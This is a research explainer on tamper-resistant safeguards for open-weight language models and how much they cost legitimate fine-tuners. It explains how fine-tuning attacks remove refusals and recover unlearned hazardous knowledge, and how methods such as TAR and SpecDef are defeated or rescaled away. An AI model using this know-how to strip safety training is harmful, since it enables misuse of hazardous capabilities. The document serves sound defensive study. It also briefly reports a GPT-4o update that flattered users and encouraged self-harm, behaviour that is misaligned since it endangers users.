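# What safeguards built to stop sophisticated attackers cost legitimate fine-tuners of open-weight AI models

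## What are tamper-resistant safeguards, and who bears their costs?

A tamper-resistant safeguard is a protection that a developer trains into an AI model so that it keeps working after other people change the model. Developers need such protections mainly for open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter. Most chatbots are trained to refuse requests such as those for instructions on making a nerve agent, but a little more training on a downloaded copy removes the refusals. A tamper-resistant safeguard is meant to make that removal slow and expensive. Companies, scientists and hobbyists also train downloaded models for harmless reasons, and a model that resists an attacker's training may resist theirs too.

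### Open weights and fine-tuning

A language model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that determine how it turns input text into output text. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, while a closed model stays on its developer's servers and customers use it over the internet. People often call open-weight models "open source", but *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) notes that most developers don't release the training data or the training pipeline.

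A developer cannot recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this by comparing two OpenAI models. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update of the closed model GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It could not do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that users were downloading more than three million times a month.

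The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines fine-tuning as adapting a model after its initial training by training it on additional data. The fine-tuner collects examples of the wanted behaviour, and a program measures how far the model's output is from each example, then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the gap. Each adjustment is a training step, and the learning rate sets its size. Researchers usually count training steps to report how long a safeguard lasts.

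Full fine-tuning changes every weight. It is demanding, because the computer must hold the weights together with several further numbers for each of them. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 study by an AI company that sells fine-tuning services, puts the requirement at roughly ten times as many chips as it takes to run the same model. The popular alternative is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. It freezes each original weight matrix W and adds a correction:

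W′ = W + γBA

A and B are two thin matrices that together hold far fewer numbers than W, and γ is a constant. Training changes only A and B, which together form an adapter. For Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with eight billion weights, the smallest adapter has about three million, under a tenth of one percent. Training an adapter takes only slightly larger hardware than running the model. Thinking Machines found that adapters learn as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets, and fall behind only when the data exceed what the adapter can store. Adapters have made fine-tuning affordable for both small clinics and attackers with the same budget.

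### Why protections outside the model fail

Developers of closed models rely heavily on filters that screen what users type and what the model answers, and on staff who watch for suspicious accounts and close them. These protections stop working once users can download the weights and run them on their own machines. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes leaving out the filter as trivial. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, also treat moderation, monitoring and access controls as inapplicable once the weights are open. Tse and colleagues expect filters that ship with a model to prevent accidental misuse and deter unsophisticated users. Protection against more determined users has to be built into the weights themselves.

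An attacker can also change the weights. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a toolkit for testing such attacks, defines tampering as any modification of a model's weights or its latent representations, which are the model's internal activity as it processes text. Tampering can be malicious or accidental.

### Refusal, unlearning and data filtering

Trained refusal is the most common built-in safeguard. The developer trains the model on harmful requests paired with polite refusals and rewards it for declining. This safeguard is shallow because the hazardous knowledge remains in the model. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, a 2026 statement on release policy, cites research showing that refusals depend largely on the first few words of an answer and that an attacker can remove them by deleting a single direction in the model's internal activity. *A Multi-Tiered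 AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers used LoRA to undo the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing.

Unlearning tries to remove the hazardous knowledge itself. A developer trains a finished model further, for example by pushing its internal representations of hazardous text towards random noise while preserving its performance on other text. Researchers often check the result with WMDP, a multiple-choice test on biological, chemical and cyber topics that serves as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. A low score can mislead, because unlearning methods have tended to hide knowledge rather than erase it. Tse and colleagues cite work that defeated leading methods by fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples.

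Data filtering acts earlier, when the developer removes hazardous documents from the training data so that the model never learns what they contain. An attacker then has no hidden knowledge to uncover and must teach the model the subject from the start. But a filtered model can still use information supplied in a prompt. Casper and colleagues describe a model ignorant of biological threats that answered questions about them well once the prompt included the relevant text.

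Much of the work on tamper resistance tries to harden refusal or unlearning. TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), a 2024 method, first unlearns the hazardous material and then trains the model against simulated fine-tuning attacks, so that such attacks make little progress. SpecDef (Spectral Deformation) instead makes further training unstable while leaving the model's answers almost the same. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, do this by rescaling parts of the weights and adding layers that cancel the change. In their tests, the defence counts as a success if the model collapses under attack. Safeguards that aim for this collapse, in which the model loses its general ability when someone fine-tunes it for harm, are called self-destructing safeguards.

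These methods have performed worse in outside tests than in the papers that proposed them. Casper and colleagues observe that those papers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of examples of harmful fine-tuning, whereas the best result outside testers have confirmed is several hundred steps.

### Who fine-tunes for legitimate purposes

A legitimate fine-tuner is a person or organisation that fine-tunes a model for a harmless purpose. An insurer, for example, might train a model on its old claims files so that it drafts letters in the house style. With open weights, the insurer can do this on its own computers without sharing the files. Some developers now build models for businesses that want to customize them. According to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026), Thinking Machines put customization ahead of beating OpenAI and Anthropic on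 benchmarks when it released its open-weight model Inkling.

Medical groups have similar reasons to keep data in-house, and their training runs can be large. Baseten (2025), a company that sells AI infrastructure, trained adapters for a clinical scribe, a tool that writes up medical notes. The largest run used 30,000 examples of about 6,000 tokens (word fragments) each, or about 180 million tokens. At 32 examples per step, a common setting, one pass through that data takes about 940 steps. Many attacks need less training than that, so the amount of training alone cannot be used to distinguish a medical user from an attacker. Biology groups face a further difficulty because the literature they want a model to master is closely related to the material developers want it not to know.

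Safeguards against harmful fine-tuning could also block safety research. To build their benchmark, Hossain and colleagues ran nine kinds of tampering against 21 open-weight models and searched over 40 configurations for each attack. Their purpose was harmless, but much of their training data was harmful by design, so a perfect safeguard would have stopped them too. Security engineers face a milder version of the problem, because both they and intruders look for software flaws. The winning team in the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, fine-tuned a model to find and repair such flaws.

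Hobbyists seldom publish their work, but it is easy to see which tools they can use. Hugging Face, a site that hosts many open-weight models, has a guide called *LoRA Without Regret* with simple instructions for reproducing the Thinking Machines results using a free software library. The guide recommends LoRA, which takes about two thirds of the computing that full fine-tuning does, for small budgets. A hobbyist who follows such a guide can train a model to write in a favourite author's style, but probably doesn't have the time or expertise to work around a model that resists fine-tuning.

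### A scale of attackers

How much a safeguard must withstand depends on who is trying to remove it. Four tiers cover most of the range.

| Attacker tier | What they do | What they have |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental remover | Fine-tunes on harmless data and weakens the safeguard without meaning to | Whatever the harmless job requires |
| Novice | Runs a published script, or downloads a copy that someone else has already stripped | Ready-made tools and little understanding of them |
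| Skilled individual | Chooses the data, the learning rate and the method, and tries again after a failure | One machine or a modest cloud budget |
| Well-funded team | Fine-tunes the whole model, edits its structure, collects its own data | Engineers, money and large computing power |

The first tier consists of legitimate fine-tuners. Training on common, harmless datasets can erode a model's refusals, so the insurer and the hobbyist can weaken them by accident. A safeguard may burden these users, but they also stand to gain from one that survives their own training. Qi and colleagues treat such accidents as a matter of average-case safety, distinct from worst-case security against deliberate attackers.

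At the other end, a team that could train a comparable model from scratch falls outside the scale, because no safeguard in someone else's weights could stop it. The tiers in between also affect one another. Tse and colleagues, whose own four-part scale runs from ordinary users to groups with a developer's resources, warn that a capable team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result. A novice can then use that model without knowing how to remove safeguards.

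The scale is a simplification, since technical papers mostly describe attacks and seldom the people behind them. The developers of TAR tested it with 28 attack configurations and claimed resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps, but did not say who might carry them out. Company policies do mention people, but often vaguely. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) compared the published safety policies of twelve developers. One, the start-up Magic, specified an attacker with the talent of a computer science undergraduate, three months and $1 million of computing. Others wrote only "low skilled" or "well-resourced", and three described no attacker.

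The number of training steps a safeguard withstands is also an uncertain guide to which tier of attacker it would stop, because thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars, as Casper and colleagues point out. A safeguard that holds for that long might stop a novice whose script stops early but barely delay a skilled individual. It is unclear whether having to gather harmful training data adds a real barrier. Qi and colleagues suggest that developers follow the makers of safes, who certify that a product withstands an expert with a stated set of tools for, say, fifteen minutes.

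### Four conditions for a good safeguard

*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (Rosati et al., 2024) sets out four conditions a defence should meet before anyone calls a model "immunized". Two of them concern the attacker.

Resistance is the amount of harmful training that a model withstands. The developer picks a measure of harmfulness and the highest acceptable level. Under strong resistance, the model never passes that level, however long the attacker trains it. Under weak resistance, it eventually does, but only after more training steps than the attacker can run. Generalization requires the defence to hold against harmful data that the developer did not use to build it, including at a minimum new examples of the same kind of harm, and ideally other kinds of harm too.

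The remaining two conditions protect everybody else. Let M be the original model, P the protected one, and g a score on some test of ability. Stability says that the two perform about equally on a set R of ordinary reference tasks before any fine-tuning:

g(P, R) ≈ g(M, R)

The usual tests include MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects, and its harder successor MMLU-Pro. Trainability says that both models learn a new harmless task H about equally well and in a similar number of steps:

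g(P after t₁ steps, H) ≈ g(M after t₂ steps, H), with |t₁ − t₂| ≤ ε

Each side is the best result that training reaches, and ε is the difference in steps that the developer will tolerate. The test needs a task that the model does badly at first, because if there were nothing to learn, a model that cannot be trained at all would pass. Passing the stability test does not show that a model can still be trained. SpecDef barely changes a model's scores on ordinary tests, but it disrupts training on any data, including harmless data.

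The 2024 paper calls trainability optional because a model nobody can fine-tune is still safe from harmful fine-tuning. That is correct as a definition of defence, but it allows a defence to remove the freedom to adapt an open-weight model, which is a large part of why people download one. The paper itself predicts strong social pressure to undo any defence that blocks harmless training.

### The costs to be weighed

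When a safeguard fails on stability, the model is worse at ordinary work from the day of release, even for people who never fine-tune it. Casper and colleagues report that methods that survive repeated rounds of attack tend to reduce the model's general knowledge and fluency. A failure of trainability affects only fine-tuners, whose training takes more steps, needs more careful settings or produces a poorer result.

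Data filtering leaves gaps in a model's knowledge, which biology and medical groups are the most likely to notice. One filter that Casper and colleagues discuss discarded many benign documents along with the hazardous ones. Running that filter took less than 1 percent of the computing used to train the model, which the developer pays for. Fine-tuners can also face higher computing costs, because they pay for every additional training step needed when a model resists fine-tuning.

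Finally, a business that finds a protected model weaker or harder to train may switch to an unprotected one. It would then also lose the safeguard against its own accidents.

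## How much ability does a protected model lose before anyone fine-tunes it?

Some protected models score about as well as the originals on general tests, while others lose more than half their score before anyone fine-tunes them. TAR is the most useful case to study because its developers released finished models along with the method, and two outside groups then ran those models on tests the developers had not tried.

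### How TAR works

In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Meta's eight-billion-weight chat model, and made separate versions to restrict biological, chemical and cyber knowledge. Training each version requires a forget set (text on the subject the model should forget) and a retain set (text it should still handle well).

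Training begins with a safeguard called random mapping, a version of the unlearning that pushes a model's representations towards noise. The developers assign a fixed random vector, or list of numbers, to each token in the forget set and train the model until its activity at every layer points in the same direction as the token's vector. They also train it in the ordinary way on the retain set. Random mapping cut accuracy on the biology part of WMDP from 70.5% to 27.3%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, but fine-tuning attacks raised it back to an average of 61.6%.

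The rest of the method is meant to prevent that recovery. The developers repeat a cycle 750 times, each time starting with a simulated attack in which they fine-tune the current model for 64 steps. Some of these attacks start with harmless text and switch to hazardous text partway, a tactic that had broken earlier versions of TAR. The developers then check how much the attacked copy has recovered, return to the weights from before the attack, and adjust them so that a similar attack would achieve less.

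To measure recovery they use a tamper-resistance loss (a loss is a number that training reduces). A language model predicts the next token by giving a probability p to every token in its vocabulary. The entropy of the prediction is

H = −Σ p log p

Entropy is highest when the model gives every possible next token the same probability. For Llama-3's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, the maximum is about 11.76 nats. TAR's loss is the negative of the entropy, so reducing it keeps the attacked copy close to random guessing on hazardous text. Earlier researchers had reversed the attacker's objective instead. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this, the attacker's error rose sharply in the first few steps but stayed low in the later ones, whereas the entropy loss eventually obstructed all 64 steps.

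Working out exactly how each starting weight affects the result of 64 training steps would take too much computation, so TAR uses a shortcut from meta-learning. It calculates the correction at the attacked weights and applies it to the weights from before the attack.

A developer who cared only about resistance could overwrite the whole model with noise. The retain loss guards against this:

L_retain = L_LM(x) + ‖h(x) − h_ref(x)‖²

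Here x is text from the retain set, L_LM is the model's ordinary error in predicting that text, h is its internal activity, and h_ref is the activity of a frozen reference copy. The squared distance penalizes the model for processing harmless text differently from before. Each cycle then reduces a weighted sum of the two losses:

λ_TR · L_TR(attacked copy) + λ_retain · L_retain(model)

The multipliers λ_TR and λ_retain set how much general ability the developer gives up for tamper resistance. For the biology version, Tamirisa and colleagues set λ_TR to 4 and λ_retain to 1.

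### The cost on MMLU

The first version of the paper reported that the biology safeguard lowered the model's MMLU score from 67.3% to 54.9%. The developers later discovered that the retain set mistakenly included hazardous text. They removed that text and retrained the models with the same settings, which gave slightly different results.

| Restricted knowledge | Original model | TAR, first version | TAR, revised version |
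|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 67.3% | 54.9% | 54.7% |
| Chemical | 68.2% | 57.9% | 56.5% |
| Cyber | 68.2% | 55.8% | 60.7% |

These scores exclude the MMLU subjects related to the restricted one, so the losses are all in subjects that TAR was supposed to leave alone. The revised models lost 10.6 points on average. Random guessing scores 25%, so the biology model lost about 30% of the original model's margin over guessing. Tamirisa and colleagues call this "a modest trade-off". The cyber model's score rose about five points between the two versions, which suggests that the loss depends heavily on what goes into the retain set.

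Much of the loss has little to do with tamper resistance. Random mapping alone lowered MMLU to 59.7%, accounting for 7.6 of the 12.6 points lost in the biology version. The four other unlearning methods compared all kept MMLU at 65% or above, although fine-tuning undid them almost as easily as it undid random mapping. When the developers skipped random mapping and trained only against simulated attacks, MMLU stayed at 62.5% and average resistance nearly matched the full method's. But the model still answered 47.3% of the hazardous biology questions correctly before any attack, so a user could get some of that knowledge just by asking.

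Raising λ_TR from 1 to 4 lowered MMLU from 62.5% to 54.7%, a loss of 7.8 points in general knowledge. It also lowered the average post-attack score on the biology part of WMDP, which tests hazardous knowledge, from 39.9% to 35.2%, a 4.7-point gain in protection. That seems a poor tradeoff for legitimate users, particularly since LoRA attacks still got past the stronger setting.

Tamirisa and colleagues also used TAR to make a model's refusals harder to remove. The model's score on MT-Bench, a test in which another AI model grades conversations out of ten, fell from 8.1 to 6.3, even though they had added 100 steps of ordinary training to restore its conversational ability. They left measuring the full effect on the model's abilities to future work.

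### Losses that MMLU misses

Qi and colleagues studied that question for the biology models. They tested both public releases, one from before the developers cleaned the retain set and one from after. All scores are percentages.

| Test | What the model must do | Original model | First TAR release | Second TAR release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Answer multiple-choice questions | 65.7 | 55.7 | 55.0 |
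| GSM8K | Solve school mathematics problems | 74.4 | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| MATH | Solve competition mathematics problems | 20.4 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| BBH | Work through varied reasoning tasks | 56.1 | 3.4 | 24.9 |
| HumanEval | Write short computer programs | 54.7 | 4.0 | 21.1 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoid repeating common misconceptions | 44.2 | 27.6 | 31.6 |

The two releases score almost the same on MMLU, each about ten points below the original. But the second release wrote five times as many correct programs as the first, and neither could do school mathematics. Qi and colleagues traced the low scores to nonsensical output on many of the test questions.

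MMLU scores probably didn't reveal this because of how evaluators score the test. On multiple-choice questions, they often compare only the probabilities the model gives to the letters A to D, so the model never has to write a sentence. A mathematics problem requires several correct steps in a row, and one garbled line can spoil the answer. Most business uses of a language model, from drafting letters to writing code, are more like the mathematics problem.

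TAR also worsened the model's answers to harmless biology questions. Qi and colleagues wrote 100 elementary questions, such as "What is microbiology?", and measured the fluency of the answers by their perplexity under GPT-2, an older language model. Perplexity is higher when text is harder to predict, as garbled text is. The original model's answers averaged 3.8, those of the first TAR release 5.0, and those of the second 16.4. Cleaning the retain set had made the unlearning more thorough, but the model lost basic biology along with the hazardous material.

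The forget set makes this result less surprising. Tamirisa and colleagues built it from 7,558 passages that a language model had labelled "Cellular Biology" and 54,258 samples from a general biology dataset, neither of which was specifically about weapons. A developer who trains a model to forget cell biology should expect it to struggle with microbiology. A more carefully chosen forget set might have done less harm.

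TAR also weakened the original model's other protections. In the second release, the share of harmful requests that the model fulfilled rose from 4.3% to 18.8% on HEx-PHI and from 22.2% to 32.2% on the similar Sorry-Bench. Qi and colleagues suspect that the new training partly erased the refusals Meta had trained in earlier. Before any tampering, attempts to trick the refusal version of TAR into harmful answers succeeded 31.4% of the time, up from 14.7% for the original model. A company that offers such a model to customers accepts more risk of ordinary misuse in return for protection against people who retrain the weights.

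### Other safeguards on a common test

TAR may reduce a model's ability unusually severely, but it is hard to compare with other safeguards because every developer picks different tests. Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench to test safeguards in the same way. Their 21 models range from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and include five protected versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct released by the safeguards' developers.

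Five of the nine kinds of tampering train the model on harmful examples with full fine-tuning or LoRA, in some cases adding a phrase or framing that encourages compliance. A sixth trains it on harmful examples in French. Two use harmless passages from books to represent accidental damage, and the last changes the model's internal activity while it runs, without changing its weights. The search over 40 configurations varied settings such as the learning rate and the number of steps separately for each model. It left out the attack on internal activity because each run took so much computation.

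For their benchmark, Hossain and colleagues measure every model's ability before tampering, because they count an attack only if the model keeps at least 90% of its original score. Without this rule, a broken model that agreed to every request would look dangerous even though it was useless to an attacker. They measure ability with 560 questions from MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question instead of MMLU's four. The model must write out an answer, and a program searches the text for the chosen letter.

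On this test the released TAR model scored about 18%, against about 45% for the original. Part of the gap arose because the TAR model gave no letter in 22% of its answers, often writing out the text of an option instead, and the grading program marked those answers wrong. Hossain and colleagues attribute 8 points of the loss to this in their main text. In their appendix, regrading with a language model that could read such answers raised the score only to 24%, a difference of 6 points. On either figure, the TAR model lost around 20 points of real ability, almost half of what the original had.

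The other four released models all stayed at 40% or above. One of them, trained with contrastive representation learning (CRL), matched the original at about 45%. CRL trains the model to represent harmful prompts in similar ways, so that it cannot respond to them in detail. But after malicious tampering, the CRL model was on average as harmful as the original, with both scoring 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1. TAR did better, lowering the worst result from 0.88 to 0.76.

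Hossain and colleagues also rebuilt seven safeguards and applied each to Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Two of the safeguards, CTRL and T-Vaccine, cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from 38%–46% to 7%–9%. CTRL rewrites training examples into more predictable text, and T-Vaccine disturbs selected layers during safety training so that the model learns to withstand disturbance. Harmfulness after malicious attacks still averaged at least 0.70, so users would have got very little protection in return for this loss of ability.

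Booster, which trains a model so that a step of harmful fine-tuning achieves less, caused a smaller loss of 14 points in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The base Llama-3-8B lost 13 points with a simplified version of TAR that simulates one attack step instead of 64.

### How far to trust the figures

Scores of 7% to 9% are slightly below the 10% that guessing would give on ten-option questions, so something besides lost knowledge must have gone wrong. The CTRL model kept repeating the answer to one of the worked examples in the prompt and ignored the question. Without the examples, it still scored 8%, and its output included the word "assistant" over and over.

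The damage probably came from the training data or settings rather than from CTRL's rewriting, because the same model did just as badly when Hossain and colleagues trained it on the same mixture of data without the rewriting. Better data or settings might avoid the damage. Hossain and colleagues had already cut the training from the original paper's 50 passes through the data to five, because 50 did even more damage.

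T-Vaccine's developers measured harmless ability by testing a model after fine-tuning it for a particular task, so they may never have intended the protected model for use straight after download. In a check on the older Llama-2-7B, Hossain and colleagues got 91.2% accuracy on one such task, close to the developers' reported 92.4%. A company with one narrow task might therefore get good results from a model that looks useless on MMLU-Pro, but a company that wants a general assistant would not.

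Most of the rebuilt safeguards used settings from their original papers, which their developers had usually chosen for other models. Better settings can reduce the loss of ability. When Hossain and colleagues searched for settings that worked against a weaker attack, Booster's loss on Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 14 points to 8, and the simplified TAR's loss on the base model fell from 13 to 7. They selected settings for lower harmfulness, so a search that also rewarded ability might reduce the loss further.

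With 560 questions, a score near 45% can be off by about four points in either direction by chance, so ranking safeguards that are a few points apart is risky. The losses from TAR, CTRL and T-Vaccine are far too large to be due to chance.

The biggest gap in the evidence is that none of the protected models had more than eight billion weights. Hossain and colleagues attacked two larger models, with 32 and 70 billion weights, but neither had an added safeguard. Tamirisa and colleagues note that TAR would need more efficient training to work at a larger scale. A bigger model may have more room to keep harmless knowledge separate from hazardous knowledge, which would reduce the losses, but none of these studies tested this. The figures give developers of today's much larger open-weight models reason to be wary of these methods, but they don't predict how much ability those models would lose.

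### What the loss means for a business

On the same MMLU-Pro questions, the unprotected Qwen3-8B scored 59%, about 14 points above the unprotected Llama-3-8B-Instruct. If the insurer that wants a model to draft letters from its claims files chose one protected with Booster at its default settings, it would lose about as much ability as if it chose Llama over Qwen. With TAR, it would lose roughly 21 points even under the more generous grading, which few buyers would accept when both unprotected models are free to download.

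The insurer would also have trouble seeing the problem in advance if the developer published only an MMLU score, because a drop from 67% to 55% looks tolerable for a model that will only write letters. Letters about claims often include calculations, and the TAR model that scored 55% on MMLU got 95 out of 100 school mathematics problems wrong. Buyers should test a protected model on samples of their own work and require written answers. Fine-tuning can restore some ability. Tamirisa and colleagues used it to raise a TAR model's economics score by five points, but it is much less clear that fine-tuning on a few thousand old letters would restore arithmetic.

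Biology and medical groups have even more reason for caution. Hossain and colleagues found that when they tampered with models, MMLU-Pro tracked changes in mathematics, coding and conversation fairly well but had no relationship with scores on LAB-Bench, a test of biology research skills. A protected model could therefore keep its MMLU-Pro score and still fail at the work these groups need. Tamirisa and colleagues say that harmless users must also keep forget-set material out of their training data, or the fine-tuned model may perform poorly. A biology group could hardly avoid that material if the forget set is full of ordinary cell biology.

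## Why does blocking harmful fine-tuning also hinder harmless fine-tuning?

Fine-tuning uses the same procedure whether the training examples are claims letters or instructions for making a nerve agent. A developer who makes that procedure fail therefore blocks both harmless and harmful training. To block only harmful training, the developer has to tie the failure to something found only in harmful data, which gets harder as harmful and harmless data become more alike.

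### Learning rate and curvature

For a model with a single weight w, a graph of the loss often looks like a valley with the best value of w at the bottom. Gradient descent, the basic method of training, measures the slope at the current point and moves the weight downhill. The learning rate η sets how far it moves:

new w = w − η × slope

Curvature, C, is how quickly the slope changes as the weight moves. In a simple valley with its bottom at zero, the slope at w is C × w, so each step gives

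new w = (1 − ηC) × w

If C is 1 and η is 0.5, each step halves the weight's distance from its best value. A learning rate of 1/C reaches that value in one step. Between 1/C and 2/C, the weight overshoots, but the swings shrink with each step. Above 2/C, the swings grow and training diverges. If C rises to 10,000 while η stays at 0.5, a weight that was 1 away from its best value is 4,999 away after one step.

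The fine-tuner can prevent this by lowering η below 2/10,000, or 0.0002. With one weight, this doesn't slow training, because the steeper slope makes up for the smaller learning rate. But a language model has billions of weights, and basic gradient descent uses one learning rate for all of them. The direction with the most curvature limits that rate, so the model learns far more slowly in every direction with ordinary curvature.

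Rosati and colleagues use a standard result from optimization theory to connect curvature with training time:

k ≥ √(2CD²/δ) − 1

Here k is the number of steps, C is the largest curvature in any direction, D is the distance from the starting weights to the best ones, and δ is how close the loss must come to its minimum. The formula applies to Nesterov's method, an accelerated form of gradient descent. This method has the best guarantee available to any method that uses only slopes. The formula assumes that the loss forms a single bowl, at least near the starting weights.

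Suppose 2CD²/δ equals 10,000, which gives a bound of 99 steps. Multiplying the curvature by 10,000 raises the bound to 9,999 steps, about 100 times as many, because the bound grows roughly with the square root of the curvature. If training time rose in proportion, the clinical scribe's pass of about 940 steps would take about 94,000. Without the single-bowl assumption, the bound for plain gradient descent grows with the square of the curvature, so the same change would multiply it by 100 million.

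These formulas give an upper bound on the number of steps needed, so a higher bound does not prove that a particular run will be slower. Rosati and colleagues therefore checked the connection on three tiny networks. As they increased the networks' singular values (explained below), both the curvature and the number of steps rose.

### How SpecDef raises the curvature

A weight matrix stretches its input by different amounts in different directions, and its singular values are the stretch factors. Rosati and colleagues prove that, in standard kinds of network, the largest curvature is at least

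a × b × c × alignment

The factor b is the largest singular value of one weight matrix, and the developer can make it as large as necessary. The factors a and c depend on the rest of the network and on the fine-tuner's training data, which the developer can't control. The alignment term, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the directions in which these parts stretch match. Unless the alignment is close to zero, a huge b means huge curvature for any data, including claims letters.

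Increasing b alone would ruin the model's answers, so SpecDef adds a correction. The developer picks some layers, five at random in most of the language-model experiments, and splits each weight matrix W into three parts:

W = UΣVᵀ

Σ holds the singular values, while U and V hold the directions. The developer multiplies the largest singular values, usually the top 25, by a factor α to get a new set Σ̃. An extra layer then shrinks the same directions by the same factor:

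(UΣΣ̃⁻¹Uᵀ) × (UΣ̃Vᵀ) = W

The two layers together do what the original did, apart from small rounding errors. The operation involves no training and takes under 15 seconds for ten layers of GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with 20 billion weights.

An example with single numbers shows why this disrupts training. Suppose a layer multiplies its input by 3, and the developer replaces it with two layers, the first multiplying by 30,000 and the second by 0.0001. The output is the same. If a training step adds 0.001 to the original layer's weight, the multiplier changes from 3 to 3.001. If the step instead adds 0.001 to the second replacement layer's weight, that weight rises from 0.0001 to 0.0011, and the combined multiplier jumps from 3 to 33.

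A fine-tuner could respond with a much smaller learning rate, but Rosati and colleagues note that many language models learn nothing at rates below about one millionth, because the updates become too small to have an effect. They suggest starting with an α of about a million, so that any stable rate is too low for the model to learn anything. In practice, a much smaller α was often enough.

A gentler kind of rescaling needs no extra layers. In a language model's attention layers, which determine how much each token influences the others, the model multiplies "query" numbers by "key" numbers. A developer can multiply the query weights by α and divide the key weights by α without changing the product, so the model still gives the same answers. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, show that training the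 rescaled model with plain gradient descent is equivalent to training the original with the query weights' learning rate divided by α² and the key weights' multiplied by α². They rescaled a model with 6.9 billion weights using an α of 1/24, then trained it on hazardous biology questions. The typical run needed 225 steps instead of 125 to answer 60% of its training questions correctly, and accuracy on new questions ended at 43% instead of 60%.

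### What happens to a training run

Rosati and colleagues tested SpecDef on Llama-3.1-8B by retraining a version that had unlearned hazardous biology and by training the ordinary model to comply with harmful requests. They also used LoRA to train GPT-OSS-20B to comply with harmful requests. They counted an attack as successful if the model answered more than 60% of the biology questions correctly, or if a classifier judged more than 60% of its answers harmful. They counted a model as collapsed, and stopped the run, when its perplexity on Wikipedia text doubled. The ranges cover several learning rates, with three runs at each.

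| Training run | Steps to succeed without SpecDef | Result with α = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, hazardous biology | 26 to 120 | Every run collapsed, after 10 to 13 steps on average |
| Llama-3.1-8B, harmful requests | 40 to 293 | At least one of three runs collapsed at every learning rate |
| GPT-OSS-20B, harmful requests | 193 to 580 | Every run collapsed within 10 steps |

Raising α to a million made every run of the second kind collapse too. Rosati and colleagues' hazardous-biology attacks also defeated the TAR models at all but the lowest learning rate, usually within about 130 steps.

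SpecDef needs a large α to work. A small increase in curvature can speed up training, because the slopes are steeper and the learning rate is still low enough to be stable. When Rosati and colleagues set α to just 10 in 20 layers of an unprotected Llama-3-8B, the model learned the hazardous biology in 20 steps instead of 100. Developers therefore can't simply lower α to make SpecDef less of an obstacle to legitimate fine-tuners, because a weak setting may help attackers.

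The mechanism does not depend on the examples being harmful, so an insurer who trained the protected Llama on claims letters at the same learning rates should expect a similar collapse. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge that their method "prevents training on all distributions", meaning every kind of data.

One of their experiments comes close to a harmless case. They used LoRA to train a version of the image generator Stable Diffusion that had lost the ability to imitate Van Gogh on 20 images in his style. The unprotected model relearned the style within ten passes through the images. The version with SpecDef had not learned it after 50, and at some settings it produced only black images. The experiment was meant to represent the copying of protected artistic styles, but a hobbyist who trains a model on their own paintings does much the same thing and would probably get the same result.

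Rosati and colleagues think SpecDef's main practical use is where there is no attacker, such as keeping people from accidentally removing a model's refusals. SpecDef is an odd fit for this, because it prevents such accidents by blocking legitimate fine-tuning. A skilled attacker can undo it by enlarging the model further.

### The cost of using the model

SpecDef seems to have almost no downside for people who only want to run the model. Scores on MMLU and three tests of reasoning and common sense changed by at most one point, even with an α of a billion. TAR lowered the MMLU score of the same kind of model by about ten points.

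The extra layers make a model larger. When Rosati and colleagues applied SpecDef to every layer of a small model, SmolLM2-360M-Instruct, it grew from 360 million weights to 876 million. Running it would take more than twice the memory for the weights and more computation for every token. Treating only five layers of a large model adds much less.

SpecDef also causes a problem that the benchmark scores do not show. Many people quantize a downloaded model, which means storing each weight with fewer digits so that the model fits on a cheaper machine. Rosati and colleagues tested quantization as a possible attack on SpecDef and found that it immediately made the model numerically unstable, because the coarser numbers could not cover the enormous range that SpecDef introduces. A hobbyist who quantizes a model to run it on a laptop could therefore break it without doing any training.

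### Making only the harmful task hard to learn

Most earlier safeguards do not raise curvature everywhere. Rosati and colleagues found that the weights of several protected models, including TAR, had singular values close to those of the original. Some of these models can still learn unrelated tasks. The researchers think that these safeguards instead make the loss unusually flat on harmful data, so that each training step achieves little. That would be better for harmless users, but the flatness is fragile. RepNoise, which pushes a model's activity on harmful text towards noise, kept accuracy on hazardous biology below 50% for 510 training steps at a low learning rate. After the researchers multiplied some of the protected model's singular values by 10, accuracy passed 60% in 26 steps.

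Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*, try to make training slow for one task and fast for another by design. They use the condition number, κ, which is the largest curvature divided by the smallest. When κ is 1, the valley is equally steep in every direction and one learning rate suits them all. When κ is large, the steep directions force a low learning rate and the shallow ones take a long time. For a simple bowl, the squared distance to the best weights after t steps is at most

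(1 − 1/κ)ᵗ × the starting squared distance

Bringing this limit down to 1% of its starting value takes 44 steps when κ is 10 and about 4,600 when κ is 1,000.

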